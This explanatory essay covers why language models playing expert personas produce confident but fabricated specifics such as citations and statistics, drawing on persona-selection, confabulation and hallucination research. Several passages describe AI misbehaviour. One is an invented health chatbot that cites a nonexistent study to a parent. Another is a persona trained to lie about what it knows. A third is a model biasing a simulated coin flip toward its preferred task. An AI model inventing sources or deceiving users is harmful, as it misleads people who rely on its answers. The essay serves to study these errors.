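# Confident expert personas and confabulated specifics in language model output

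## A character's statement and the network's stored knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, and the training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting what comes next in a document. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such a network to hold conversations with users. By default it writes as a helpful assistant, but on request the same network will write as a doctor, a tax lawyer or a professor of Roman history.

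In such roles, models readily produce specifics, meaning checkable details such as citations, statistics, dates, names and quotations. Some are correct and others match nothing real, but the prose around them is equally fluent and assured. Many people call the false ones hallucinations. Confabulation is a narrower term for false specifics that are arbitrary, changing from one run to the next for no relevant reason.

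In an invented case, a health website runs a chat model under the instruction "You are a senior epidemiologist with thirty years of experience." A parent asks whether damp housing gives children asthma. The model says it does, and cites as the best evidence a 2011 cohort study by Tervonen and Adeyemi, which followed 4,812 children and found asthma 37 percent more common in damp homes. The study, both authors and all the numbers are fictitious. The parent sees only the reply and has to decide whether anything supports it.

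### How a reply comes about

A network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes the probability of a token given those before it as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). In sampling, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. No step in this loop looks up facts in a list, so what the network has learned about asthma research can affect the text only through the probabilities, and the figure 37 may not exist anywhere before the loop generates it.

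A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. The network gives each candidate token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the candidates for the percentage are 37, 28 and 42, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The probability of 37 rises to about 66 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to about 42 percent at T = 2. In the limit as T approaches zero, the program always takes the top candidate, which is called greedy decoding. The epidemiologist would then give 37 every time, even though the other two figures have a combined probability of 50 percent at T = 1.

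At ordinary settings, a reply is one draw from many possible replies, which matters even for easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4 percent.

The epidemiologist also answers closed-book, meaning from the weights alone, without search or supplied documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained a model to answer questions with no accompanying article, so that it had to "look up information" in its own parameters (another word for weights). If the model could search the web, it might copy a correct citation from a page, and the citation would be little evidence of what the network has stored.

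A model can process a fact in training without storing it in usable form. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training data could be searched. Larger models answered more questions without a supplied text, but models of every size improved sharply when given a passage from the data they had trained on. A model can also be fluent without stored facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text, and a three-billion-parameter model fell from 40.3 percent correct to 3.8 on LAMA, a test of factual recall. These models could still work from a supplied passage, and when they did, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than that of ordinary models. The best current models store far more than the small ones in these studies, but the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across professional fields, is 68 percent, according to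 *All evaluations*, a results page from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

### Where the character comes from

The instruction at the top of the epidemiologist's conversation is a system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's first message and that is usually hidden from the user. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain why a few such lines are enough. The network continues text in the way its training data make likely, and the likely continuation of a character description is what someone who fits it would say.

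Developers also shape a default character, the Assistant persona, through post-training, a later phase in which they adjust the weights to make replies in sample dialogues more helpful and accurate. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical essay, treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many. An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests how strong this default is. When researchers presented text written in another role as the Assistant's, the network at first assigned that text a very low probability, and the mismatch shrank only as more of the text accumulated.

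Unlike post-training, a system prompt does not change the network's weights. Telling a model that it is a senior epidemiologist therefore adds no knowledge of epidemiology to the network, though it can change which stored facts appear in the reply and how confident the reply sounds.

### Four combinations

A network encodes a fact if it reliably outputs that fact in response to neutral questions, or if researchers can recover the fact from the network's internal activity. Whether the character asserts the fact is a separate question, so there are four possible cases.

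| | The character asserts a specific | The character abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the fact | The Assistant names Paris as the capital of France | A model denies knowing about an event that its weights cover |
| The network does not encode the fact | The epidemiologist gives a sample size with no stored study behind it | A very small model declines a specialist question |

Shanahan and colleagues use the example that Paris is the capital of France. The training data state this fact many times in contexts where accuracy matters, so a knowledgeable character will almost certainly get it right. But a character can assert something false while the network encodes the truth. Andreas gave GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at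 the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and the generated text then corrected the mistake and explained the physics.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a thought experiment about a character who denies knowing something the network has stored. The network can voice Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is sincere. The network's weights contain the results in either case.

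Users should want to see the remaining cell more often, in which the model lacks the answer and abstains. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1 percent. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a low rate means that the model mostly abstained when it lacked the answer. It does not measure how many questions the model answered correctly.

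The parent on the health website can see which column the reply falls in, but not which row.

### From "the expert said it" to "the network knows it"

The tempting inference runs through four premises.

1. The character, a senior epidemiologist, stated an exact result without hedging. This is simply true; it is in the transcript.
2. Epidemiologists who state exact results without hedging usually know them. This is roughly true of people. A person normally has the figure from reading the study, and an invented citation can end a career.
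3. The character talks as epidemiologists talk, so what holds for them holds for the character. Here the argument breaks. Training pushes the network towards text that resembles expert text, and the resemblance is one of wording. The reading and checking that made the wording trustworthy happened away from the page.
4. The network produced the character's words, so the network has stored whatever the character knows. This fails for a separate reason. A novelist can write that a chemist knows the formula for a cure without having any formula. The chemist's knowledge is part of the story, and the novelist's is not.

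A character's assertion can still be evidence that the network has encoded a fact, but its strength depends on how often the character would assert the same thing if the fact were not encoded. In Bayes' rule, the odds that the fact is encoded, given the assertion, equal the prior odds multiplied by P(assertion | encoded) / P(assertion | not encoded). Suppose, for illustration, that the network has encoded one such study in five, and that the epidemiologist cites a study 95 percent of the time when it is encoded and 90 percent when it is not. A citation then raises the probability that the study is encoded from 20 percent to about 21. If the epidemiologist instead abstained 90 percent of the time when the study was not encoded, an identically worded citation would raise the probability to about 70 percent.

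Inferring ignorance from a denial goes wrong in the same way, as Bob and the Olympics show.

### Models as authors of characters

Research supports the comparison with a novelist. Andreas built an encyclopedia, meant as a miniature version of the internet, whose authors disagreed. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labels showing who wrote what. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and the rest only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state early in an article. So the network had learned to infer an author and stay consistent with that author, though its output as a whole followed no coherent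 set of beliefs. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on people who disagree to encode, as a whole, a belief about any given proposition, and that beliefs belong to the authors it simulates.

A network without a single belief can still store a great deal of information, including that Paris is the capital of France, but it may not have a single persona that always reports this information.

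Attributing a model's answers to a more careful author helps, up to a point. Andreas recounts an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 percent of a model's answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, compared with 58 percent when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith". That prompt also described the aim of answering truthfully and gave truthful examples, so the improvement can't be credited to the professor's title alone. Even with this prompt, 42 percent of the answers attributed to the professor were wrong.

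Shanahan and colleagues add that the author does not plan the character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chat model told to think of an object need not pick one at all, because each answer only has to fit the earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Tervonen and Adeyemi's sample size may likewise not have been fixed before it appeared in the reply.

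A false statement may also come from stored information that is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. They compare this to a person stating a falsehood in good faith, and distinguish it from making things up and from playing a deceptive character.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extend the account to post-trained assistants. In their formal statement of the persona selection model, pre-training, the initial phase of text prediction, gives a network a distribution over possible characters. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. It raises the probability of the kinds of Assistant that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the kinds that would not. The result is still a distribution, so which Assistant appears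 also depends on the context of the conversation and on random sampling.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the gap between character and network with a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong. The author may also have been unable to write the character any better, for instance because they shared the mistaken belief. A third possibility is that the line serves a purpose unrelated to the character, such as hiding a coded message in the digits. Marks and colleagues count only this third explanation as evidence against their model, and they attribute most of the odd mistakes of AI assistants to one of the first two.

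The epidemiologist's citation most resembles the work of an author who does not know enough, though the author need not believe anything false about a 2011 cohort study. An author who does not know the literature, writing a scene in which an expert cites it, has to supply some name and some number. Readers spot the error about boiling water at once because everyone knows the right answer, but they are unlikely to notice a wrong figure for how many children a cohort study followed, which almost nobody knows offhand.

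### How far the account reaches

These authors all limit their claims. Andreas says the experiments he reviews reveal narrow slices of belief and intention rather than general-purpose representations. Shanahan and colleagues write about base models, which have had no post-training. They warn that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down with further training.

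Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. The views they consider range from the network being a neutral engine, with every goal belonging to a character, to the network having alien goals of its own and using the Assistant as a mask. One of their experiments is evidence against the purest form of the neutral view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and let the model continue the user's text at the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the task it preferred, 88 percent of the time, and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, the base model typically put the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences had apparently spread into the user's text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training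 may make future models less like characters.

One reader of the original post argued that its supporters could have explained most of the evidence equally well had it come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. An author replied that some results would have been hard to count in the model's favour if reversed, such as a network that learned archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a test. In its experiments, models learned from stories in which characters began to talk like pirates, or in Shakespearean English, when someone was rude to them. The Assistant picked up the habit more strongly from the more helpful character, which it resembled. In a related experiment, a system prompt that made the model sarcastic reversed this pattern.

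Most of this dispute is about whether the network has goals of its own, which doesn't affect whether it has stored a study by Tervonen and Adeyemi. For the parent on the health website, it is enough that the same weights can produce a physicist who is right about falling objects and a novice who is wrong about them.

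## What counts as confabulation

Suppose the parent looks up the 2011 cohort study and finds no trace of it. The citation is false, but that doesn't show where it came from. The training data might have contained the same false citation, or the website's operator might have written it into the system prompt. It might also be a confabulation, in which case the epidemiologist could easily have cited a different study if the parent had asked again.

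### False and arbitrary

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random draws. In the paper's example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes gives the right answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes names a different mutant, KRAS G12D.

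They also asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. One answer was that the protein inhibits the mTOR pathway, which regulates cell growth. In further runs, the answers were that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, that it suppresses genetic recombination by blocking an enzyme called Dmc1, or that it promotes the breakdown of lipids in the liver. Any of these answers would seem plausible in a biochemistry textbook, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the model had given others.

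A single reply can't reveal whether a claim is arbitrary, because arbitrariness depends on the whole range of replies a model might give to a question. It also comes in degrees. Farquhar and colleagues measure it with semantic entropy, which rises as sampled answers spread over more meanings.

The random seed is irrelevant to any factual question, but the relevance of other factors is less obvious. The number of children in a cohort study doesn't depend on whether a professor or a student reports it, so a false number that changes with the role assigned in the prompt is arbitrary. A request to explain the study to a ten-year-old may reasonably change how much detail the reply contains, but it shouldn't change the number.

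Some definitions of confabulation include a cause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulation as a model answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or mutually inconsistent replies. Farquhar and colleagues also attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, though their definition doesn't require it. Leaving the cause out is safer, because models also give wrong and inconsistent answers to questions they can answer correctly.

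### Hallucination, bullshit and the clinical term

Hallucination is a broader term than confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that it originally meant content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, but it now covers many kinds of failure. A summary that contradicts its source is a hallucination even if the model makes the same mistake on every run.

Confabulation was a clinical term long before chatbots existed. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, review its uses in psychiatry and philosophy and find no settled definition. It can be a symptom of dementia, but researchers also report it in healthy people, including young children and participants in experiments on decision-making. Pantsar and Fabry quote Bortolotti and Cox, who hold that people who confabulate make statements that are inaccurate or badly supported by the evidence, and believe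 them. Robins gives a narrower account, limited to memory, in which people confabulate when they seem to remember an event that either never happened in their past or resembles a real one only by coincidence.

A patient whose invented memory happens to match a real event still confabulates in Robins's sense. Farquhar and colleagues require the answer to be false, and their technical definition leaves out belief.

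Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" both fail as metaphors for chatbot mistakes. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and chatbots perceive nothing. They also have no personal past to misremember, unlike people who confabulate about their memories. This is a good reason not to infer from the word "confabulation" that something like human memory has gone wrong inside the network. It barely affects the technical definition, since anyone can check whether a claim is false and whether it varies without taking a view on memory. The same definition could be given to the term "arbitrary falsehood" instead.

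A third candidate is bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses to mean speech by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry recount that Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which isn't. Hicks and his colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. But Frankfurt points out, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false, so the label can apply to a chatbot's correct statement about Paris as well as to the study by Tervonen and Adeyemi. Someone who accepts the label as a description of how chatbots work still has to find out which details to trust.

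### Neighbouring kinds of error

Several other kinds of statement look the same on the page as a confabulation.

| | Truth | Does it change with irrelevant factors? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | False | Yes | A different function for STARD10 on each run |
| Learned misconception | False | Little or not at all | A popular myth that the training data repeat |
| Lie or scripted falsehood | False | No, but it changes with the instruction or reward behind it | A false sales figure that an operator tells the model to state |
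| Outdated fact | True once, false now | Little or not at all | France as football world champion |
| Lucky guess | True | Yes | G12C, from a model that also answers G12D |
| Error despite knowledge | False | Often | A wrong capital city, from a model that names the right one when asked plainly |

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude consistent errors caused by bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think it is unhelpful to group these with confabulations because the mechanisms differ even where the symptoms look similar. A method that detects errors through variation in a model's answers will miss consistent ones.

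Lucky guesses are easy to overlook because they pass fact-checks. If a model answers G12C in seven runs out of ten and G12D in the other three, the same unstable process produced the seven true answers and the three false ones, and the definition separates them only by whether they are true. For a user who can't look up the answer, "unsupported specific" is the more useful term because it covers any detail, true or false, that has no support in the prompt or context.

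An error despite knowledge is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly when asked neutrally. This category overlaps with confabulation. For example, a model might name the right capital when asked plainly but three different wrong ones when a chatty user asks. Those wrong answers would be errors despite knowledge and, because they are arbitrary, also confabulations.

### Hard cases

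Suppose that Adeyemi were a real epidemiologist who works on asthma but never wrote the 2011 study. In ten runs the model names Adeyemi every time and gives six different titles. It is better to judge each detail separately, because calling the whole citation a confabulation would hide the link that the network has apparently stored between this author and this field. The title is a confabulation, and so is the claim that Adeyemi wrote a paper with that title, but the author and the specialty are real. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar when they test biographies, breaking them down into individual factual claims.

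Suppose a novelist asks the model for a scene in which a professor cites a paper, and the paper's title changes with every draft. The title is arbitrary and matches no real paper, but this isn't confabulation because nobody is claiming that the paper exists. The epidemiologist on the health website is also a made-up character, but the website offers her reply to the parent as information about the world. If the novelist's assistant later copied the professor's citation into a factual essay, the citation would become a false claim made by a person.

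A false statistic that never changes is the hardest case to classify. If the epidemiologist's 37 percent stays the same only because of greedy decoding, it is still arbitrary, since it would vary at an ordinary temperature.

But if the model still gives 37 at higher temperatures, with new wording and in a different role, the figure is not a confabulation under this definition, even if no study reports it. The model may have learned it from a mistaken web page, or 37 may be its strongest default for a plausible percentage. Repeating the question can't show which. Some readers will feel that an invented number should count as a confabulation however often it recurs. Excluding such numbers means that "not a confabulation" doesn't imply "has a source", but it lets an outsider test whether an answer is arbitrary.

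### Errors on questions that a model can answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that models make despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. It classifies wrong answers by whether the model has that knowledge and how certain it is of the wrong answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
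| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here is measured from the probabilities of the model's answers, not from how assured the prose sounds, so an epidemiologist who writes without a single "perhaps" can still fall in the right-hand column. Most confabulations belong there, because when an answer has low certainty, sampling the model again could easily produce a different one. The unchanging 37 percent would be an uninformed guess. Simhi and colleagues include both memorised falsehoods and confident fabrications in that category.

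The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, three small open models with fewer than ten billion parameters each, far fewer than leading chatbots. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The experiments included only questions with very short answers, and the models answered them without looking anything up.

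To find out what each model knew, the researchers showed it three example questions with answers, followed by the test question. They collected one answer with greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and compared all six with the reference answer. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched and as unknown if none did. On TriviaQA, about 66 percent of facts were known and about 30 percent unknown. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 32 and 63 percent. The researchers left out the 3 to 5 percent of questions that fell in between.

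They then put the known questions to the same models again, with one example in place of three and some added text at the start. There were four kinds of added text:

- Realistic prompts included ordinary requests for help and an instruction to be a knowledgeable assistant who sticks to verifiable facts.
- Truthful prompts demanded accuracy, for instance by telling the model to offer only fully correct information.
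- Persona prompts expressed a request for help in the voices of ten characters.
- A student prompt, with deliberate spelling mistakes, told a story about two students taking a hard test. The weaker student answers the questions and only needs to pass.

The table gives the percentage of known questions that each model then got wrong.

| Model and question set | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Student |
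|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

Models got about 4 to 14 percent of known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Demanding accuracy didn't prevent these errors. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. A similar instruction led Mistral to place the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

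Some of these errors may have little to do with the added text, because the researchers also cut the number of examples from three to one, and none of the four settings was a one-example prompt with nothing added. The comparison between the columns is sounder, since every column used one example.

Wording clearly affected which facts a model got wrong. For any two of the four settings, a model missed only 29 to 47 percent of the known questions in both settings, out of those it missed in at least one. To that extent, the errors were arbitrary as well as contrary to what the model knew.

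### Whose voice the persona prompts used

Averaged over the six rows, the persona prompts produced errors on 8.1 percent of known questions, and the truthful prompts on 7.3 percent. The full prompts, which Simhi and colleagues list in an appendix, don't support concluding from this difference that an expert persona does little harm.

To write the prompts, the researchers took ten characters from an existing collection and had ChatGPT rephrase one request, for help with some very hard questions, as each character would put it. The characters include a hesitant user who says "um", a cheerful Australian, a nervous grandmother and a bartender who promises to be in the model's debt. All ten are users asking for help, not experts giving answers. The experiment therefore shows how the models responded to different kinds of user, not how they respond when a prompt says "You are a senior epidemiologist".

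The student prompt comes closer because it has a character answer, though a weak one. It produced the highest error rate in five of the six rows, but its average was only 8.7 percent, and the spelling mistakes may account for part of the difference. The role closest to an expert is the knowledgeable assistant in the realistic setting. That setting had the lowest average, 6.8 percent, but it mixed this instruction with ordinary requests for help, so we can't attribute the low rate to the role.

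Real expert roles appear elsewhere in the appendix. Four graduate students rated how neutral various prompts sounded, including some that cast the model as a British historian or a political analyst. On a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading), this group averaged 2.33, close to the 2.56 for the realistic prompts. So the raters didn't perceive such roles as pushing the model towards an answer. The error rates above don't cover these prompts.

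### Confident errors

Simhi and colleagues were most concerned about errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones and classed an answer as certain if its certainty exceeded that cut-off.

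By these standards, between 9 and 43 percent of the errors despite knowledge were certain. These percentages don't apply to all wrong answers or to all answers. If a model missed 100 of 1,000 known questions, between 9 and 43 of its 1,000 answers would be confident errors.

The range is wide partly because the studies' measures give different results. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the share was about 40 percent by first-token probability and 20 percent by semantic entropy. Confident errors also occurred in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma and in versions of the models that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Tuning seemed to make the probabilities less informative. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

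Confident errors were also less arbitrary than other errors, which makes them poor examples of confabulation. With certainty measured by first-token probability, Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by about 41 percent from one realistic prompt to another, compared with about 14 percent for equally large random samples of its errors. Confident errors were also harder to catch. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones.

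### Are six matching answers enough?

All these results depend on the six-answer test. If a model passes it without having stored the fact, a later mistake is an unlucky guess rather than an "error despite knowledge."

A temperature of 0.5 favours the top answer, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and a single wrong one 20 percent. At 0.5, the right answer rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94.1 percent. The greedy answer is certain to be right, and the chance that all five samples are right is 0.941⁵, or about 74 percent. So a fact that the model gets wrong one time in five at a temperature of 1 would usually count as known.

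The six answers also come from the same question wording and the same set of examples, so they test only whether the answer is stable across random seeds. Some questions are also easy to guess. For example, a model that has stored only the location of the island of Java has few oceans to choose from when asked which ocean the Java Trench is in.

In one of two defenses of the test, Simhi and colleagues reran it on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, varying the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the examples. On average, two settings gave the same classification (known, unknown or in-between) for 92 to 94 percent of questions. A version with no examples agreed with the others only about 80 percent of the time. This is a concern because people who use chatbots rarely supply examples, and the later prompts contained fewer examples than the knowledge test. Agreement between settings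 also shows only that the test measures something stable, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not try to use this check to validate the classifications directly.

Their other defence uses steering, a technique that changes a network's internal activity while it generates an answer. The researchers recorded this activity as lists of numbers at the last token of many right and wrong answers, and computed the average for each group, F for factual answers and H for hallucinated ones. They then replaced the activity E in 48 selected components of the network with

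E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push and was 5 in the main experiments. Steering supplies no outside information about a particular question. If it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the right answer was presumably available in the weights already. It should therefore help with errors despite knowledge and do little for errors that come from ignorance.

The results largely fit this prediction. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown ones. On Natural Questions the ranges were 7 to 23 percent and 2 to 7 percent. This is good evidence that the two groups differ on average, but much weaker evidence about any single question, because steering failed to correct more than three quarters of the errors on supposedly known questions. A right answer that was only a strong guess might also be easier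 to restore than one the model never produced.

A model that fails the test may still know the answer. Simhi and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others which found that a model can encode a fact internally and still consistently fail to generate it. Automatic grading could also mark correct answers wrong because it required an exact match with the reference, but when the researchers checked 40 supposed errors by hand, only one was essentially correct.

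Checking whether six answers match is thus a reasonable way to sort thousands of short trivia questions into groups with meaningful averages, but it doesn't establish that a network has encoded one particular fact. Establishing that would require either that the network also give the same answer to neutral questions in other wordings, or that researchers recover the fact from its internal activity.

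## Why models produce exact details without a stored fact

The epidemiologist's reference to Tervonen and Adeyemi contains a year, two surnames, a sample size and a percentage. A network can generate all of these without having stored any such study, because its training data contain a great many references in the same format, and the format is much easier to learn than the facts.

### The form of a reference, token by token

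The network builds the reference in small steps. At each step, the text so far makes some kinds of continuation likely, whether or not the network has stored the fact needed to choose correctly.

| Next piece of text | What the usual form makes likely | What only a stored study could settle |
|---|---|---|
| "2011" | A year from the last few decades | The year of this study |
| "cohort study" | A common design for research on childhood illness | Whether the researchers followed children over time |
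| "by Tervonen" | A surname, perhaps one common in the field | Who led the study |
| "and Adeyemi" | A second surname, or "and colleagues" | Who else wrote it |
| "4,812 children" | A number in the thousands that isn't round | The sample size |
| "37 percent" | A moderate increase in risk | The result |

A model can give a token a high probability without a stored fact to support it. Suppose the network splits the surname "Tervonen" into the tokens "Ter", "von" and "en". After the first two, the third may be almost certain because few other surnames begin that way. Its probability comes from spelling and would be just as high if no one named Tervonen had ever studied asthma.

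At other steps, many tokens are plausible. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 8 percent to 2011, 1 percent to Tervonen, 2 percent to Adeyemi, 0.2 percent to 4,812, and, as assumed earlier, 50 percent to 37. The probability of this exact combination is their product, about one in 60 million. The probability that the reply contains some reference in this format could still be 95 percent. If the network had stored a real study, the first few tokens would make most of the others nearly certain.

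The format also leaves a model few places to abstain. In published text, the words "a cohort study by" are almost always followed by a name, and almost never by an admission that the writer has forgotten it. A model can abstain most easily before it begins the reference. After that, it continues from the details it has already written, so a later sentence will probably repeat the same two authors and the same 4,812 children. Consistency within a reply is therefore weak evidence that a study exists.

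*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested how a small open model from Google completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8 percent. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, its top candidate was "golf", at 12.1 percent. Greedy decoding would output the top candidate in both cases, so a reader would see no sign of the difference in probability.

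Fabricated references often contain real parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model cited a 2010 paper, giving four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The paper does not exist, but some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal's name each match a different real source. A reader who looked up only the journal or one of those authors would have found something real.

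### Facts that appear only once

A network can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but birthdays follow no such rules, so seeing a million of them doesn't help it predict the next one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this difference to derive a lower bound on errors, extending an earlier argument by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

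The bound rests on counting facts that occur only once. Suppose a training text contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of a president's, and one each for two private people. Two of the ten statements appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how likely the next statement from the same source is to be about somebody new. If many people have appeared only once, there are probably many others who haven't appeared yet.

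Pre-training teaches a network to match its training text. If birthday questions in that text usually come with answers, the network will usually answer them too, even for people who never appeared in training. For those people it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once (a singleton rate of 20 percent), about 20 percent of the network's answers should be false, even if every statement in the data was true.

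In their formal version, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate then satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the network assigns to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

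For birthdays, |E| is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point, and the third term matters more. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples but less than 8 percent for one million. For 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The ten statements show how the counting works, but the theorem gives a useful bound only for a very large data set.

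A network can get the once-mentioned facts right and still satisfy the bound. It could memorise both private people's birthdays, for example, because its errors would be about people who never appeared in its training data. The bound uses the singletons only to estimate how many such people there are.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers errors of other kinds. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors picked at random, and use the network as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the number of possible errors. Suppose it wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10 percent of what the network would generate, although they account for only 5 percent of the test. This is where the factor of two in the theorem comes from:

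err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and no network can do that for a birthday it was never given.

### Objections to the bound

The bound's most important limit is that it applies only to calibrated networks. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pre-training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the network's predictions. Post-training can change this. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. So the theorem explains why a base model invents birthdays, but it can't be used to predict how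 often the Assistant persona will do so.

Real references are also less random than birthdays. A researcher who has written six papers on damp housing is a good guess for who wrote a seventh, so a network can do better than chance at naming a study's author even when it has never seen the two linked. The sample size is closer to random, as the theorem assumes, because the topic gives little reason to expect 4,812 rather than 4,813.

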